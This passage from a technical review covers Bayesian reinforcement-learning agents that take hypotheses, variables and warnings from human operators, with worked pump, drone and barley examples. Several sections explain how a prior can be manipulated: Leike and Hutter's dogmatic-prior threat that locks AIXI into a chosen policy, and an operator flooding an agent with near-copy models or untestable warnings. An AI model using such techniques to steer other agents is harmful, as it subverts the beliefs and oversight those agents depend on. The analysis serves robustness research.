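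The agent also queries the expert when it can't explain its rewards. Suppose two harvests both have high yield and high protein, but the one without fungus brings 20 points and the one with fungus brings 10. No reward function of yield and protein alone can produce both rewards, so the agent asks what else matters. The expert doesn't have to give a complete answer, so it might say "bad publicity" even though fungus matters too. This test works because the same state always brings exactly the same reward. If rewards varied at random, the agent would ask about differences that had no cause.

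The third kind of question is about what a known variable affects. The agent asks it when it can find no plausible effect for that variable.

### Fitting a new variable into the network

For each variable, the agent assigns a probability to every set of parents it considers reasonable. Suppose it gives 0.8 to the hypothesis that yield depends only on crop size, and 0.2 to the hypothesis that yield depends on crop size and nitrogen. When it learns about fungus, it moves a tenth of each hypothesis's probability to a version that adds fungus as a parent. The two old hypotheses now have 0.72 and 0.18, and the versions with fungus have 0.08 and 0.02.

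This tenth is the entry weight for all the hypotheses in which fungus affects yield, taken together. As under the abstention rule, the odds between the old hypotheses stay the same, and the new ones gain no probability from explaining past harvests. But a new hypothesis starts with a higher probability if the old one it extends had a higher probability.

The agent then replaces its counts from past harvests with a summary that has the weight of K imaginary harvests. K is 20 in the main experiments, even if the agent has seen a thousand harvests. The agent starts any table that involves fungus at even odds. If it had learned that a good crop gives a high yield 80% of the time, that probability starts at 50% under a hypothesis that adds fungus as a cause of yield, both with fungus and without.

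Finally, the agent searches for the most probable combination of parent sets that has no loops and connects every variable to the reward.

### The experiments

Innes and colleagues randomly generated ten decision problems, each with seven actions, seven prior conditions and seven outcomes. These were all yes-or-no variables, so each problem had over two million possible states. The reward ranged from 0 to 50 and depended on five of the variables. The agent started with one action and one outcome. Each version of the agent ran 100 times per problem, with 3,000 pieces of evidence in each run. A message from the expert counted as one piece and used up a turn in which the agent could have acted. The standard agent chose a random action 30% of the time.

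The main measure was policy error, which is how much lower the expected reward of the agent's final policy is, on average, than that of the best policy. The table shows results for the problems on which the standard agent did best and worst.

| Agent | Policy error, best problem | Policy error, worst problem | Total reward, best problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.34 | 0.97 | 70,043 |
| Never adds variables | 1.85 | 3.05 | 69,541 |
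| Knows every variable from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 | 72,701 |
| Resets its beliefs at each new variable | 0.78 | 1.44 | 70,079 |
| No preference for simple networks | 1.21 | 1.30 | 36,760 |
| Standard, with an impatient expert | 0.51 | 1.10 | 48,726 |

Adding variables clearly improved the final policy, but on the best problem it raised total reward over the whole run by less than 1%. Policy error on that problem differed by about 1.5 points, roughly 6% of the average reward per step. Much of a run passes before the agent has learned what it lacks, and the expert's messages take up turns. The impatient expert sent up to 15 times as many messages as the default one. The agent improved sooner with the impatient expert but earned 30% less in total.

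The agent that knew every variable from the start did better than the standard one, so discovering variables late hurts performance. But it took three to eight times as long to run, because it had to consider many more possible causes before it had data to rule them out. The agent with no preference for simple networks ran out of memory or time in at least 70% of its runs, which explains its low total reward. The agent that reset its beliefs discovered 17 variables on average, compared with 19 for the standard agent.

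Innes and colleagues designed the barley problem so that the missing variables would matter. The agent that never added variables soon stopped improving, while the standard agent reached a near-optimal policy. In one run they examined, the standard agent never discovered weeds or insect infestation, but it compensated by linking the number of insects in the area directly to yield. It also reversed the link between nitrogen and protein but still chose well.

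### What the agent takes on trust

Innes and colleagues assume that the expert is sincere, competent and knows the whole problem, but doesn't know exactly what the agent believes. If the expert says that temperature affects weeds, the agent gives a probability of zero to every network without that link, and evidence from later harvests can't change that. They leave to future work how an agent should treat an expert who might be wrong.

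They also assume that the agent's initial vocabulary is incomplete but not wrong. The agent can add variables but never remove them, and it must connect each one to the reward. If a mistaken neighbour blamed a harmless mould for the deformed crops, the agent would have to give the mould some effect. Something similar may have happened in the barley run, where the agent's network linked rainfall to local people's concern about pesticide. Innes and colleagues attribute that link to the preference for simple networks and a shortage of data, but the rule that every variable must affect something probably contributed.

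The agent can observe a new variable as soon as the operator names it. A real farming robot would also have to learn what the fungus looks like, and the pump agent would need a grit sensor. Even then, neither would have the variable's earlier values.

A new action is easier to handle. Innes and colleagues assume that the agent never performs an action by accident, so it can infer that it didn't use fungicide in any past season. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail. For example, a robot might lean on a button it doesn't know about.

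### From single decisions to sequences

Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, extended the method to problems in which one action affects the next decision. When their agent learns of a new action, it adds a model for that action without changing its other models. When it learns of a new variable, it initially assumes that the variable makes no difference. For example, if the agent had found that a good crop gives a high yield 80% of the time and then learned of fungus, its initial estimate would be 80% with or without fungus. The earlier agent would start from 50%.

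Innes and Lascarides considered two ways to keep the old data. One was to estimate the new variable's past values, but this requires repeated passes through the whole history. The other was to score hypotheses that use the new variable only on data that includes it. That comparison is unfair because a hypothesis scored on ten steps will usually have a lower total log loss than one scored on a thousand. They therefore discard the old counts, as in the earlier paper, and keep a summary of what the agent inferred from them. The abstention rule avoids the same unfairness by assigning the new hypothesis the agent's own loss for the missing steps.

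Their convergence theorem guarantees that the agent's average shortfall eventually drops below the expert's tolerance, as long as every variable matters to the best policy in some situation. The agent may still not learn the best policy, because an expert who finds its performance acceptable stops volunteering advice.

In one test problem, a robot has to buy coffee and take it to its owner, and gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. The problem has six variables and four actions, but the robot starts with only the ability to move and the variable for whether its owner has coffee. With the default expert, it learned the best policy within 1,000 steps. A more tolerant expert typically never told it that it could fetch an umbrella, although this made little difference to its total reward. A larger problem, in which a factory shapes, paints and joins parts, has 14 variables,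 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action. The agent learned to behave optimally there too, but the expert's tolerance affected its progress more. In both problems, it learned faster than a version that restarted its learning at each discovery.

### Choosing where to ask, and teaching what matters

In these systems, the expert decides when to suggest a better action. *Where to Add Actions in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2017) instead lets the agent choose the states in which to ask a human for a new action. Otherwise, people might spend their effort on states that hardly matter. For example, an operator could devise a response to a flood that happens once in ten years while the agent handles every cold morning badly. The paper's selection method, Expected Local Improvement, performed well in simulations, including some with over a million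 actions and some with poor simulated experts. The experts supplied actions without predicting their effects, so the agent still had to learn what each action did.

A person can also teach a robot a missing concept by physically moving the robot. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a laptop. The person pushes the arm away, but none of the features in the robot's reward function explains the push. The robot estimates how well its known features explain the push, and if the estimate is below a threshold, it asks the person to teach it a new feature.

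The person places the arm above the laptop, where the missing feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. This movement is called a *feature trace*. A trace with 21 recorded positions gives 210 pairs in which the earlier position should score higher. A small neural network learns from these pairs to give each position a score between 0 and 1. The robot adds the score to its reward function with a starting weight of zero, then uses the original push to adjust the weight. In tests with a real arm and a simulated one, Bobu and colleagues found that this method took less human input than learning from full demonstrations, and that the resulting reward generalised better. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) adds a version in which the person teaches each feature before demonstrating the task.

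The taught feature describes what the person wants, so the person's later corrections test it. The robot already records the positions of its joints and of nearby objects, including the laptop. Once it has learned the feature, it can calculate the feature's value for any earlier moment in the log, as the pump agent can with a question about temperature. It can't do this for a variable that no sensor recorded.

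### What old data can show about a new variable

Suppose the pump's log covers a thousand hours, 800 of them good, and the operator proposes the grit model with its rates of 0.95 and 0.35. If a quarter of hours are gritty, independently of one another, the model gives every past hour a 0.8 probability of being good. The old 0.8 model does the same, so the log is no evidence for either over the other. If the 0.8 model is the only incumbent, full credit and the abstention rule give the grit model the same entry weight.

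The log can still provide evidence against some versions of the claim. If the operator had said that three quarters of hours were gritty, the model would have implied an average of 0.5, but 800 good hours in a thousand effectively rule that out. If grit came for several days at a time, the bad hours should cluster, and the agent could check whether they do.

With a grit sensor, the agent can compare the models directly. If the grit model is true, the evidence favours it over the 0.8 model by about 0.19 nats per hour. If it enters with a weight of one tenth, its weight would reach one half after about 12 hours.

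That calculation assumes the operator knows both rates. If the operator knows only that a quarter of hours are gritty, the agent has much more to learn. An average of 0.8 could come from a success rate of 1 in clean hours and 0.2 in gritty ones, or from 0.73 in clean hours and 1 in gritty ones. A log ten times as long would give a more precise average but would not determine the two rates.

The bypass valve creates a different gap. It was shut for every hour in the log, so the agent's estimates for the shut setting remain valid, but the agent has no data for the open setting.

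Before hearing about grit, the agent had good reason to prefer the main pump, which holds the level in 80% of hours on average, to the backup, which does so in 60%. If grit doesn't affect the backup, the main pump is still the better choice in clean hours, when its rate is at least 73%. In gritty hours, the main pump's rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, so the agent can't tell which pump to use until it has run the main one in some of those hours.

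## Testing an operator's hypothesis by acting

If the pump agent switches to the backup whenever its sensor detects grit, it never learns how the main pump copes with gritty hours, and it keeps the belief about those hours that it got from the operator's model. An agent's actions determine its data, so a false hypothesis can survive because the agent never takes the actions that would refute it. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that even AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take.

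### What a test is worth

*Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines the *value of information* as how much more future reward an agent can expect from an information-gathering action than from the alternatives. If the value is positive, the agent should gather the information.

Suppose the agent has two equally probable models of the main pump in gritty hours. One gives a success rate of 1 and the other a rate of 0.2, so the average is 0.6, the same as the backup's rate. Ten gritty hours lie ahead. If the agent uses the backup throughout, it expects 6 good hours. If it runs the main pump until the first bad hour and then switches to the backup, it expects 10 good hours under the first model and 5.5 under the second, an average of 7.75. The main pump's expected performance in the first hour is no better than the backup's, but trying it adds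 an average of 1.75 good hours over the ten because the agent can switch after a bad hour.

An agent that plans with a mixture captures this value if it makes a single plan in which later choices depend on earlier results. AIXI does this because it averages its models' predictions before it plans. The mixture's prediction for the second hour depends on what happened in the first, so the plan includes the switch to the backup.

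To plan this way, an agent must predict how its own beliefs will change. *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) makes that prediction a separate part of the planner. The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because the possible beliefs multiply with every step, and *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) uses short-sighted estimates instead. Tree search can also miss the benefit of gathering information. It tends to simulate information-gathering actions less often because they delay reward, and it may never find the sequence of actions in which the information leads to more reward.

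### What DynamicHedgeAIXI leaves out

DynamicHedgeAIXI misses this benefit because it averages the values of separate plans. With ten gritty hours ahead, the first model gives a value of 10 to running the main pump now, and 9.6 to running the backup now and the main pump afterwards. The second model gives 5.6 to the main pump and 6 to the backup. Both pumps average 7.8, so the agent has no reason to prefer the trial. A single plan over the mixture favors starting with the main pump, with a value of 7.75 compared with 7.55 for starting with the backup.

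The averages are equal because the agent computes each plan as if that plan's model were correct. Each plan's choices for the second to tenth hours are therefore the same whichever pump runs in the first hour. The later hours cancel out, so the comparison depends only on the expected reward of the first hour.

Michael Littman and colleagues introduced this shortcut, called *QMDP*, in 1995 for problems in which the agent can't observe the full state of its environment. Here the hidden part is which model is right. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) explains that QMDP values actions as if the hidden state will become visible at the next step, so an agent that uses it reduces its uncertainty only as a side effect. According to the survey *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), QMDP's estimate is never below the true value. That is why the average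 of 7.8 slightly exceeds 7.75, and why DynamicHedgeAIXI overvalued opening the valve box in the earlier example.

*Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) notes that QMDP agents do sometimes investigate. Suppose a tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the other, and −1 for listening. Opening either door has an average value of −45. Listening has a value of 9, because the plan for each tiger position then opens the safe door. The agent therefore listens, but only because opening either door is dangerous.

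A search that updates the counts in its simulated futures could account for the value of learning which model in a single hypothesis's family is right. But an operator's new hypothesis is separate from the existing ones, so the agent never plans actions to test it against them. The agent's random actions early in a run may show which hypothesis is right, but it chooses them without regard to what the new hypothesis predicts.

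### Planning to answer the operator's question

An operator may want to know which hypothesis is right even if the agent's task doesn't require it. *Resolving Multiple-Dynamic Model Uncertainty in Hypothesis-Driven Belief-MDPs* (Dagan, Becker and Sunberg, 2025) describes an operator monitoring a drone that behaves strangely during an inspection flight, possibly because a rotor has failed. The operator lists several explanations, and the drone must then divide its effort between the inspection and manoeuvres that would show which explanation is right. Dagan and colleagues call this *hypothesis-driven planning*.

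Suppose a drone has two explanations, a failed rotor and a gust of wind, and gives each a probability of 0.5. Flying straight leaves these probabilities unchanged if both explanations predict the same result. In a hard left turn, the drone would drift with probability 0.9 if a rotor had failed and 0.2 if the cause was wind. The probability of a failed rotor rises to 0.82 if the drone drifts and falls to 0.11 if it doesn't.

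The agent's belief consists of a probability for each hypothesis and, for each hypothesis, a distribution over the state, such as the drone's position and speed. The agent updates both after every action.

1. For each hypothesis, it moves the distribution over states forward according to that hypothesis's equations of motion.
2. It corrects each distribution using the new sensor reading.
3. It multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the reading, averaged over the states it predicted.
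4. It rescales the hypotheses' probabilities to add up to 1.

The planner applies the same update inside its simulated futures. It draws a hypothesis and a state from the current belief, generates a reading from them, and updates the whole belief before it evaluates the next action. Its plans can therefore include a test and a response to the result, which is not possible with DynamicHedgeAIXI's separate plans.

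The agent's reward is its task reward plus *w* times a bonus. The bonus is 1 at the first step where a hypothesis reaches a chosen probability, if this happens before a deadline, and 0 at every other step. Dagan and colleagues compared this bonus with a more common one that rewards low entropy at every step.

They tested both bonuses on two simulated problems. In the first, a sensor tracks three moving objects and can measure one accurately at each step. The operator suspects that the third object isn't following its usual equation of motion and proposes two alternatives. The agent has 30 steps to reach a probability of 0.8 for one of the three hypotheses. In the second, sensors track five objects in low Earth orbit, one of which starts to behave oddly. It may have deployed a small solar panel, a large one or none. The agent has 1,600 seconds to decide, in 60-second steps.

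| Problem | Bonus | Task reward | Mean steps to decide | Correct by deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three moving objects | None | 52.9 | 30.5 | 34% |
| | Decision, *w* = 50 | 51.3 | 12.2 | 84% |
| | Decision, *w* = 75 | 50.1 | 12.1 | 86% |
| | Entropy, *w* = 50 | 46.0 | 14.2 | 76% |
| Objects in orbit | None | 0 | No decision | 0% |
| | Decision, *w* = 150 | −8.2 | 14.3 | 90% |
| | Entropy, *w* = 150 | −13.6 | 13.2 | 80% |

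In the first problem, the decision bonus more than doubled the share of correct decisions and reduced the task reward by only 3%, compared with 13% for the entropy bonus. In the orbit problem, the agent with the entropy bonus kept investigating after it had an answer, and changed its original plan 36.75 times on average, compared with 14.25 with the decision bonus.

The savings in task reward are much larger than their standard errors, but the lead over the entropy bonus in correct decisions is less certain. The first problem had 50 runs per setting, so the difference between 84% and 76% is four runs. The second problem's results seem to come from 20 runs, which would make the difference two runs.

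The agent earns the decision bonus for being confident, whether or not it is right. This works in the simulations because the true hypothesis is always on the list. If the drone's real fault were not on the list, such as a loose battery, the agent would still tend to become confident in the least bad explanation listed, and it could earn the bonus for a wrong answer.

The list of hypotheses also stays fixed once planning starts. An operator who thought of the battery halfway through the flight would need a version of the method that can add hypotheses during planning. The agent would have to give the new hypothesis an initial weight. It would also need a distribution over the drone's state under that hypothesis, which it could build by replaying the recorded readings.

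*POMDPs for Autonomous Science Exploration* (Guirguis, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) applies similar planning to geological surveys. Its planner maintains beliefs about the ground's physical properties and replans as those beliefs change. In tests on hyperspectral images of real terrain, it gained 2.5 times as much information as the best competing information-theoretic method.

### A warning the agent never tests

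The only risk in these tests was lost time. Suppose instead that the pump agent's reward is in dollars and that it can run the main pump at its usual speed (action A) or at high speed (action B). Ten incumbents with equal weight all predict that B earns 10 dollars more per hour than A. An operator adds an eleventh model, which agrees with them about A but predicts that B will burn out the motor at a cost of 1,000 dollars. Under the abstention rule with equal weights, the new model enters with a weight of 1/11.

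The expected value of B relative to A is 10/11 × 10 − 1/11 × 1,000, or about −82 dollars, so the agent chooses A. All eleven models predict the result of A equally well, so the new model's weight stays at 1/11 and the agent chooses A every hour after that. It would try B only if the new model's weight were below 1/101, or about 1%.

If the choice will recur, a single plan over the mixture could still favour trying B once. The agent would have a 10/11 chance of gaining 10 dollars in every remaining hour and a 1/11 chance of losing 1,000 dollars once and returning to A, so the trial is worthwhile if more than ten hours remain. DynamicHedgeAIXI never makes this calculation, because the incumbents' plans use B in all later hours whatever the agent does now, and the newcomer's plan never uses it. B's expected value therefore stays 82 dollars below A's at any horizon.

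A false warning costs the agent 10 dollars an hour, so after 100 hours it has cost as much as the accident would have. The agent may eventually disregard the warning, but for bad reasons. If the operator adds 91 more models that agree with the incumbents, the warning's weight falls to 1/102 and the agent tries B, although nobody has learned anything new about high speed. An agent that drops its lowest-weighted model to make room for a new one could delete the warning and run the pump at high speed an hour later.

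The rule for weighting new hypotheses also affects whether a warning stops the agent. With equal weights, a warning that arrives as the 102nd hypothesis is too weak from the start to stop it. If new hypotheses instead share a reserve of half the prior, and each takes half of what is left, a warning that arrives as the sixth new hypothesis is also too weak, because it enters with 1/127 of the belief.

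### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter proved that a threat of this kind can make AIXI follow almost any policy. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, choose any policy that a computer can run and a small number ε, and then build a *dogmatic prior* as follows.

1. They start with an ordinary mixture over all computable environments.
2. They add an environment that makes the same predictions as the mixture while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it.
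3. They weight the added environment and the original mixture in the ratio 1 to ε.

While the agent obeys, both parts predict equally well, so the threat keeps a weight of 1/(1 + ε). Departing from the policy can earn at most 1, and only if the threat is false, so the expected value of departing is at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects the policy to earn more than ε. With ε = 0.1, the threat has a weight of 10/11, and an agent that expects only slightly more than a tenth of the maximum reward from the policy will never try anything else.

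In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing at random. The theorem extends to most Bayesian agents if someone can set their priors freely. An important exception is an agent with an ever-growing horizon whose models all allow it to recover from any mistake.

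Leike and Hutter's threat has ten times the weight of all the alternatives together. The pump operator's warning needs only 1/11 of the total weight because the loss it predicts is 100 times the gain. An operator could block every action except one by submitting, for each of the others, a warning that the agent's ordinary experience could not contradict. The weight such warnings deserve depends partly on how much the agent should trust the operator.

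The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks a model at random, with probability equal to its belief in that model, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. In the pump example, the agent's first draw would have a 10/11 chance of making it run the pump at high speed, because the chance depends on the weight the agent gives the warning and not on the size of the loss. Leike proves that the regret of Thompson sampling, measured here in reward, grows more slowly than time, but only in environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

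If the warning is true, the agent is right not to explore. Leike and Hutter concede that BayesExp, an agent with added exploration, must take actions that it predicts will very likely be extremely harmful or dangerous. The safety of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent depends on untested warnings, such as the model in which a burst tank ends all reward.

The case for trying B therefore depends on whether the damage is permanent. Suppose burning out the motor costs 1,000 dollars and also stops the pump permanently. If the usual speed earns at least 100 dollars an hour, trying B is not worthwhile however many hours remain, because each additional hour adds at least as much to the expected loss as to the expected gain.

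### Cheaper ways to test a warning

The agent could instead test the motor without risking it. Suppose a five-dollar inspection would reliably show whether the motor can stand high speed. With 20 hours left, inspecting first is worth 168 dollars under the mixture plan, and trying B immediately is worth 91 dollars. DynamicHedgeAIXI would reject the inspection at any horizon, because the five dollars counts as wasted in each of its separate plans. Even if someone ordered the inspection, the result would not change the models' weights, because all eleven models predict a reward of −5 and the agent scores them only on how well they predict reward.

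A bonus for settling the question can encourage such tests, but it also makes dangerous tests more attractive. In the pump example, a bonus of more than 82 dollars would justify running the pump at high speed even if the agent had only one hour left. The planner in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) has separate settings for risk and information gain, so a designer can reward the agent for learning and still penalise it for taking risks.

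If no inspection is available, the agent can ask the operator for a consequence it can safely check. Suppose the operator says that the casing will probably overheat at a moderate speed that can't harm the motor. The revised model gives overheating a probability of 0.9, and the incumbents give it 0.1. If the casing stays cool, the odds against the warning go from 10 to 1 to 90 to 1, which is not quite enough for the agent to try B. A second cool run raises them to 810 to 1, so the agent tries B. If the casing overheats on the first run, the weight of the warning rises to 47%. To make these updates, the agent has to score the models on casing temperature as well as reward.

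*MINT* (2026) uses questions in a similar way. It represents what the agent doesn't know as a family of possible decision problems, then narrows the family by asking a human questions in natural language. An answer about the casing gives the agent something to test, whereas an answer to "Are you sure?" would only be more testimony from the same source.

Even with a testable hypothesis, an agent may not know how to test it. In *Empirically Verifying Hypotheses Using Reinforcement Learning*, Marino, Szlam and colleagues (2020) put agents in small simulated worlds whose rules changed each episode. Each agent received a sentence about the rules, such as a claim that crafting with a stick produces a torch, and earned 1 point for judging it correctly or lost 1 for judging it wrongly. Half the sentences were true. Random actions didn't reveal which ones, and standard reinforcement learning did no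 better than chance in three of the four kinds of world. It struggled because the agent had to interpret the results of its actions to learn which were informative, but couldn't learn to interpret those results without first taking the right actions.

Marino and colleagues solved this by starting with hypotheses that had three parts: a condition, an action and a result. At first they rewarded the agent for making the condition and the result change, without asking for a verdict. After further training, the better version of the agent in each kind of world judged between 87% and 93% of hypotheses correctly, including some without the three-part form. These figures are somewhat inflated because they had discarded runs that scored below 90% at an intermediate stage. Still, the experiment suggests that an operator should state a warning in this form: "If the pump runs at moderate speed for ten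 minutes, the casing will overheat."

Simulation can help the agent prepare for a danger it can't safely test. The self-driving system in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses "Hypothesis Injection" to plan for pedestrians it can't fully see. It makes a temporary copy of its belief, adds pedestrians who suddenly surge forward, reverse or freeze, and plans with the copy, leaving its actual belief unchanged. The pump agent could likewise work out how to limit the damage from a burnt-out motor without treating the warning as more likely to be true.

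A simulation that contains only the agent's own models can't show whether the warning is true. The motor would survive every simulated high-speed run under the incumbent models and burn out in every one under the operator's model. An independent simulator, such as one the manufacturer has checked against real motors, could provide evidence, which the agent could weigh as it would the result of an imperfect inspection.

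## How far the agent should trust the operator

If the agent can't safely test a warning, its choice depends on the weight it first gave that warning. Under the abstention rule with equal weights, that weight is 1/N, no matter who proposes the hypothesis. An agent with ten models gives an eleventh a weight of 1/11, whether it comes from an engineer who has run the pump for twenty years or a visitor who is guessing.

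If the agent can test the engineer's hypothesis, it loses little by giving it the same initial weight as each existing one. Suppose all ten existing models predict a success rate of 0.5 and the engineer correctly proposes 0.8. With equal weights, the engineer's model starts at a probability of 1/11, and evidence from the main pump takes about 12 hours to raise it to 1/2. An agent that trusted the engineer enough to start the model at 1/2 would save those 12 hours.

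### Many copies of one idea

Giving every model an equal share of the belief also lets the operator gain influence by adding near-copies of one model. Suppose the operator adds 30 new models to the same ten incumbents, all 30 with success rates very close to 0.8. Together they hold 30 of 40 shares, or 75% of the belief, whereas a single new model would have held 9%. The agent's prediction for the main pump is 0.53 after one copy and 0.73 after thirty. The backup holds the level six hours in ten, so the agent stays on the backup after one copy, but six copies are enough to make it switch to the main pump.

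Once the main pump is running, its results soon correct any error. If the true rate is 0.5, the copies lose their three-to-one lead in about five hours. After the last copy arrives, the thirty copies together can add at most ln 4 (about 1.39) to the log loss the agent would have with the incumbents alone.

Copies of a warning do more damage. In the high-speed example, where the incumbents expect a gain of 10 dollars an hour, a single warning with a weight of 1/11 stops the agent only if it predicts a loss of more than 100 dollars an hour. Thirty copies, with a combined weight of 75%, stop it if they predict a loss of more than 3.33 dollars an hour. The agent then never runs the pump at high speed and never tests their prediction, so their weight stays at 75%.

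A partial remedy is to divide one share among all the models that arrive together. The 30 copies then get 1/11 between them, about 0.3% each. But this rule also penalises an operator who submits 30 different explanations at once. If one of them is the correct 0.8 model, it needs about 18 more hours of evidence than if it had been submitted alone.

The operator can avoid having a share divided among the copies by submitting one copy an hour. Each copy then counts as a separate proposal with a full share, and together they reach 75% again unless the agent's observations distinguish them from the existing models. The agent could reject new models whose predictions are almost the same as an earlier model's, but two models that make the same predictions about everything the agent has seen may make different predictions about high speed.

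Giving each operator a fixed share of the prior for all their models works better. If that share is half, the operator can't gain more than half of the agent's belief just by adding models, whether the models arrive in one day or over a year. But someone has to set the share, which requires judging how far to trust the operator.

### Learning how reliable the operator is

The agent could learn that from experience. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, describe an agent that does so with a source that recommends actions. The agent can't fully observe its surroundings. It keeps a belief over their possible states and over five types of suggester, numbered 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. A suggester of type λ recommends an action with probability proportional to

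e^(λ × Q)

where Q is the action's value in the present state. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, a suggester of type 0 picks among them at random, and one of type 1 recommends them with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A suggester of type 10 almost always recommends the best.

Suppose the agent knows the state and initially assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to the five types of suggester. If the suggester recommends the worst action, the agent's belief that the suggester is random rises from 0.10 to 0.58. If the suggester recommends the best action, that belief falls only to 0.04. The bad recommendation changes the belief more because the better types hardly ever make it, whereas a random suggester picks the best action a third of the time.

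Asmar and Kochenderfer tested this on two standard problems, using programs to make the suggestions. In Tag, the agent chases a moving target on a grid. The table shows the agent's average reward per trial when it received a suggestion at every step.

| Agent | Type 1 suggester | Type 2 suggester | Type 5 suggester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets no suggestions | −10.7 | −10.7 | −10.7 |
| Doesn't model the suggester's quality | −13.7 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
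| Assumes type 5 | −9.7 | −5.1 | −2.8 |
| Learns the type | −8.0 | −5.0 | −2.8 |

The agent that learned the type did almost exactly as well as agents that knew it from the start.

A second version of the agent assumed a 5% chance at each step that the suggester's type had changed, for example because a human had become tired. It recovered faster when a good suggester turned bad, but it also forgot faster. Without new suggestions, its belief about the suggester's type returned to an almost even spread in about 33 steps, roughly the length of a trial.

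In further tests, the agent got a suggestion only if it asked, and in Tag each question used up a move. With a random suggester, an agent that assumed type 5 asked 21.6 times per trial and scored −15.0, compared with −10.8 for an agent that never asked. The learning agent asked 0.33 times per trial and scored −11.3. The version that allowed for change kept checking, asked 5.75 times and scored −12.6.

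In RockSample, the other problem, a robot collects rocks, and the agent lost one point for each question it asked. Neither learning agent asked any questions, even when the suggester was of type 10. An agent that simply assumed type 5 earned 11.8 with that suggester, compared with 10.2 without suggestions. Asmar and Kochenderfer regard not asking as rational, because the agents' initial beliefs didn't justify losing the point. But without asking, the agents could never learn how good the suggester was. A few questions without a penalty at the start would have let them find out.

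A hypothesis would need a different score, because it makes predictions and doesn't recommend an action. The agent could check each of the operator's models fifty hours after it arrives to see whether it has predicted better than the existing models. It could then use the operator's record on these checks to set the entry weight of the operator's next model.

Such a record builds up slowly. The agent needs about 36 proposals on average to distinguish, at odds of 20 to 1, an operator whose models succeed 70% of the time from one whose models succeed half the time. The simulated operator in the DynamicHedgeAIXI experiments made about 20 proposals in a whole run, whereas the suggesters in Tag could make a suggestion at every step.

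### When operators say how sure they are

An operator can also tell the agent how much weight a claim deserves. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* represents such statements in subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. The three add up to 1. A base rate a gives the probability that applies if nobody has an opinion, and the opinion as a whole corresponds to a probability of

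b + a × u

An adviser who says only "50%" may know nothing about the claim, or may have good evidence that it is as likely to be true as false. In the first case u = 1, which leaves the base rate unchanged. In the second case b = d = 0.5.

In the experiments, an agent crossed a frozen lake of 144 cells, a fifth of them holes, and earned 1 point for reaching the goal. Before training, an adviser rated some cells from −2 to +2, and the program adjusted the probabilities of moving into them. Each of the four possible moves starts with a probability of 0.25. A warning about a hole lowers the probability of stepping into it to 0.21 if u is 0.8, to 0.14 if u is 0.5 and to zero if u is 0. The program then rescales the four probabilities to add up to 1.

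An agent without advice reached the goal an average of 607 times in 10,000 attempts. The table shows the averages with one human adviser.

| Share of cells rated | u = 0 | u = 0.4 | u = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,908 | 4,727 | 1,908 |
| 5% | 7,576 | 1,718 | 629 |

Two people each rated 10% of the cells, and each was less certain about cells farther from their own corner. Their ratings raised the average to 7,552 when their corners were the start and the goal. When they had the other two corners, the average was 4,925.

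These results show that discounting good advice makes it less useful. The human advisers labelled the holes and the goal correctly, and the experimenters set the uncertainty. Stating uncertainty should help most when the advice is wrong, but no adviser in the experiments mistook a hole for safe ice. The advisers gave opinions about which cells were good, and the program turned these into preferences among actions, so the agent received no new model of the lake.

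The same formula could set the entry weight of a new hypothesis, with 1/N as the base rate. With ten incumbents, a rumour that the operator passes on with u = 1 would enter at the usual 1/11. If the operator declared b = 0.4 and u = 0.6, the hypothesis would enter at 0.45. An operator could claim high confidence every time, so the agent would still have to compare the operator's earlier claims with how the models turned out.

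### Judging a source by beliefs it has shaped

Asmar and Kochenderfer's agent scores recommendations against its own action values, which it computes from a correct model of the problem. The pump agent has no such model, so the same method could make it distrust an operator who knows more than it does. Suppose it trusts the 0.5 model and values ten hours on the main pump at 5 and ten on the backup at 6. The operator knows that the true rate is 0.8 and keeps recommending the main pump. Each time, a suggester of type 1 would recommend the main pump with probability 0.27, and a random one with probability 0.5. If the agent starts with equal belief in these two types, five correct recommendations make it 96% sure that the operator is guessing.

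Now suppose the operator first adds the thirty copies, so the agent values ten hours on the main pump at 7.25. The same five recommendations then lower the probability it assigns to the operator guessing to 10%. The recommendations look sensible to the agent because they agree with values that came from the operator's own models, and they would look just as sensible if those models were wrong.

*Interpretive Blindness* (Asher and Hunter, 2021) analyses this circle for someone who learns about the world only from testimony. In its example, the learner starts with a belief of 0.6 that a source is trustworthy. Each new instalment of the source's testimony has a probability of 0.8 if the source is trustworthy and 0.2 if it isn't. Trust rises to 0.86, then 0.96, then 0.99, and belief in what the source reports rises with it, even if the instalments contain no new information. Eventually the learner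 dismisses whatever conflicts with the source, because it comes from sources the learner trusts less.

An agent makes a mistake if it counts each repetition of a claim as new evidence. Once an operator has said that a valve sticks, we would expect them to say it again whether or not they are reliable, so the second statement should hardly change the agent's trust in them.

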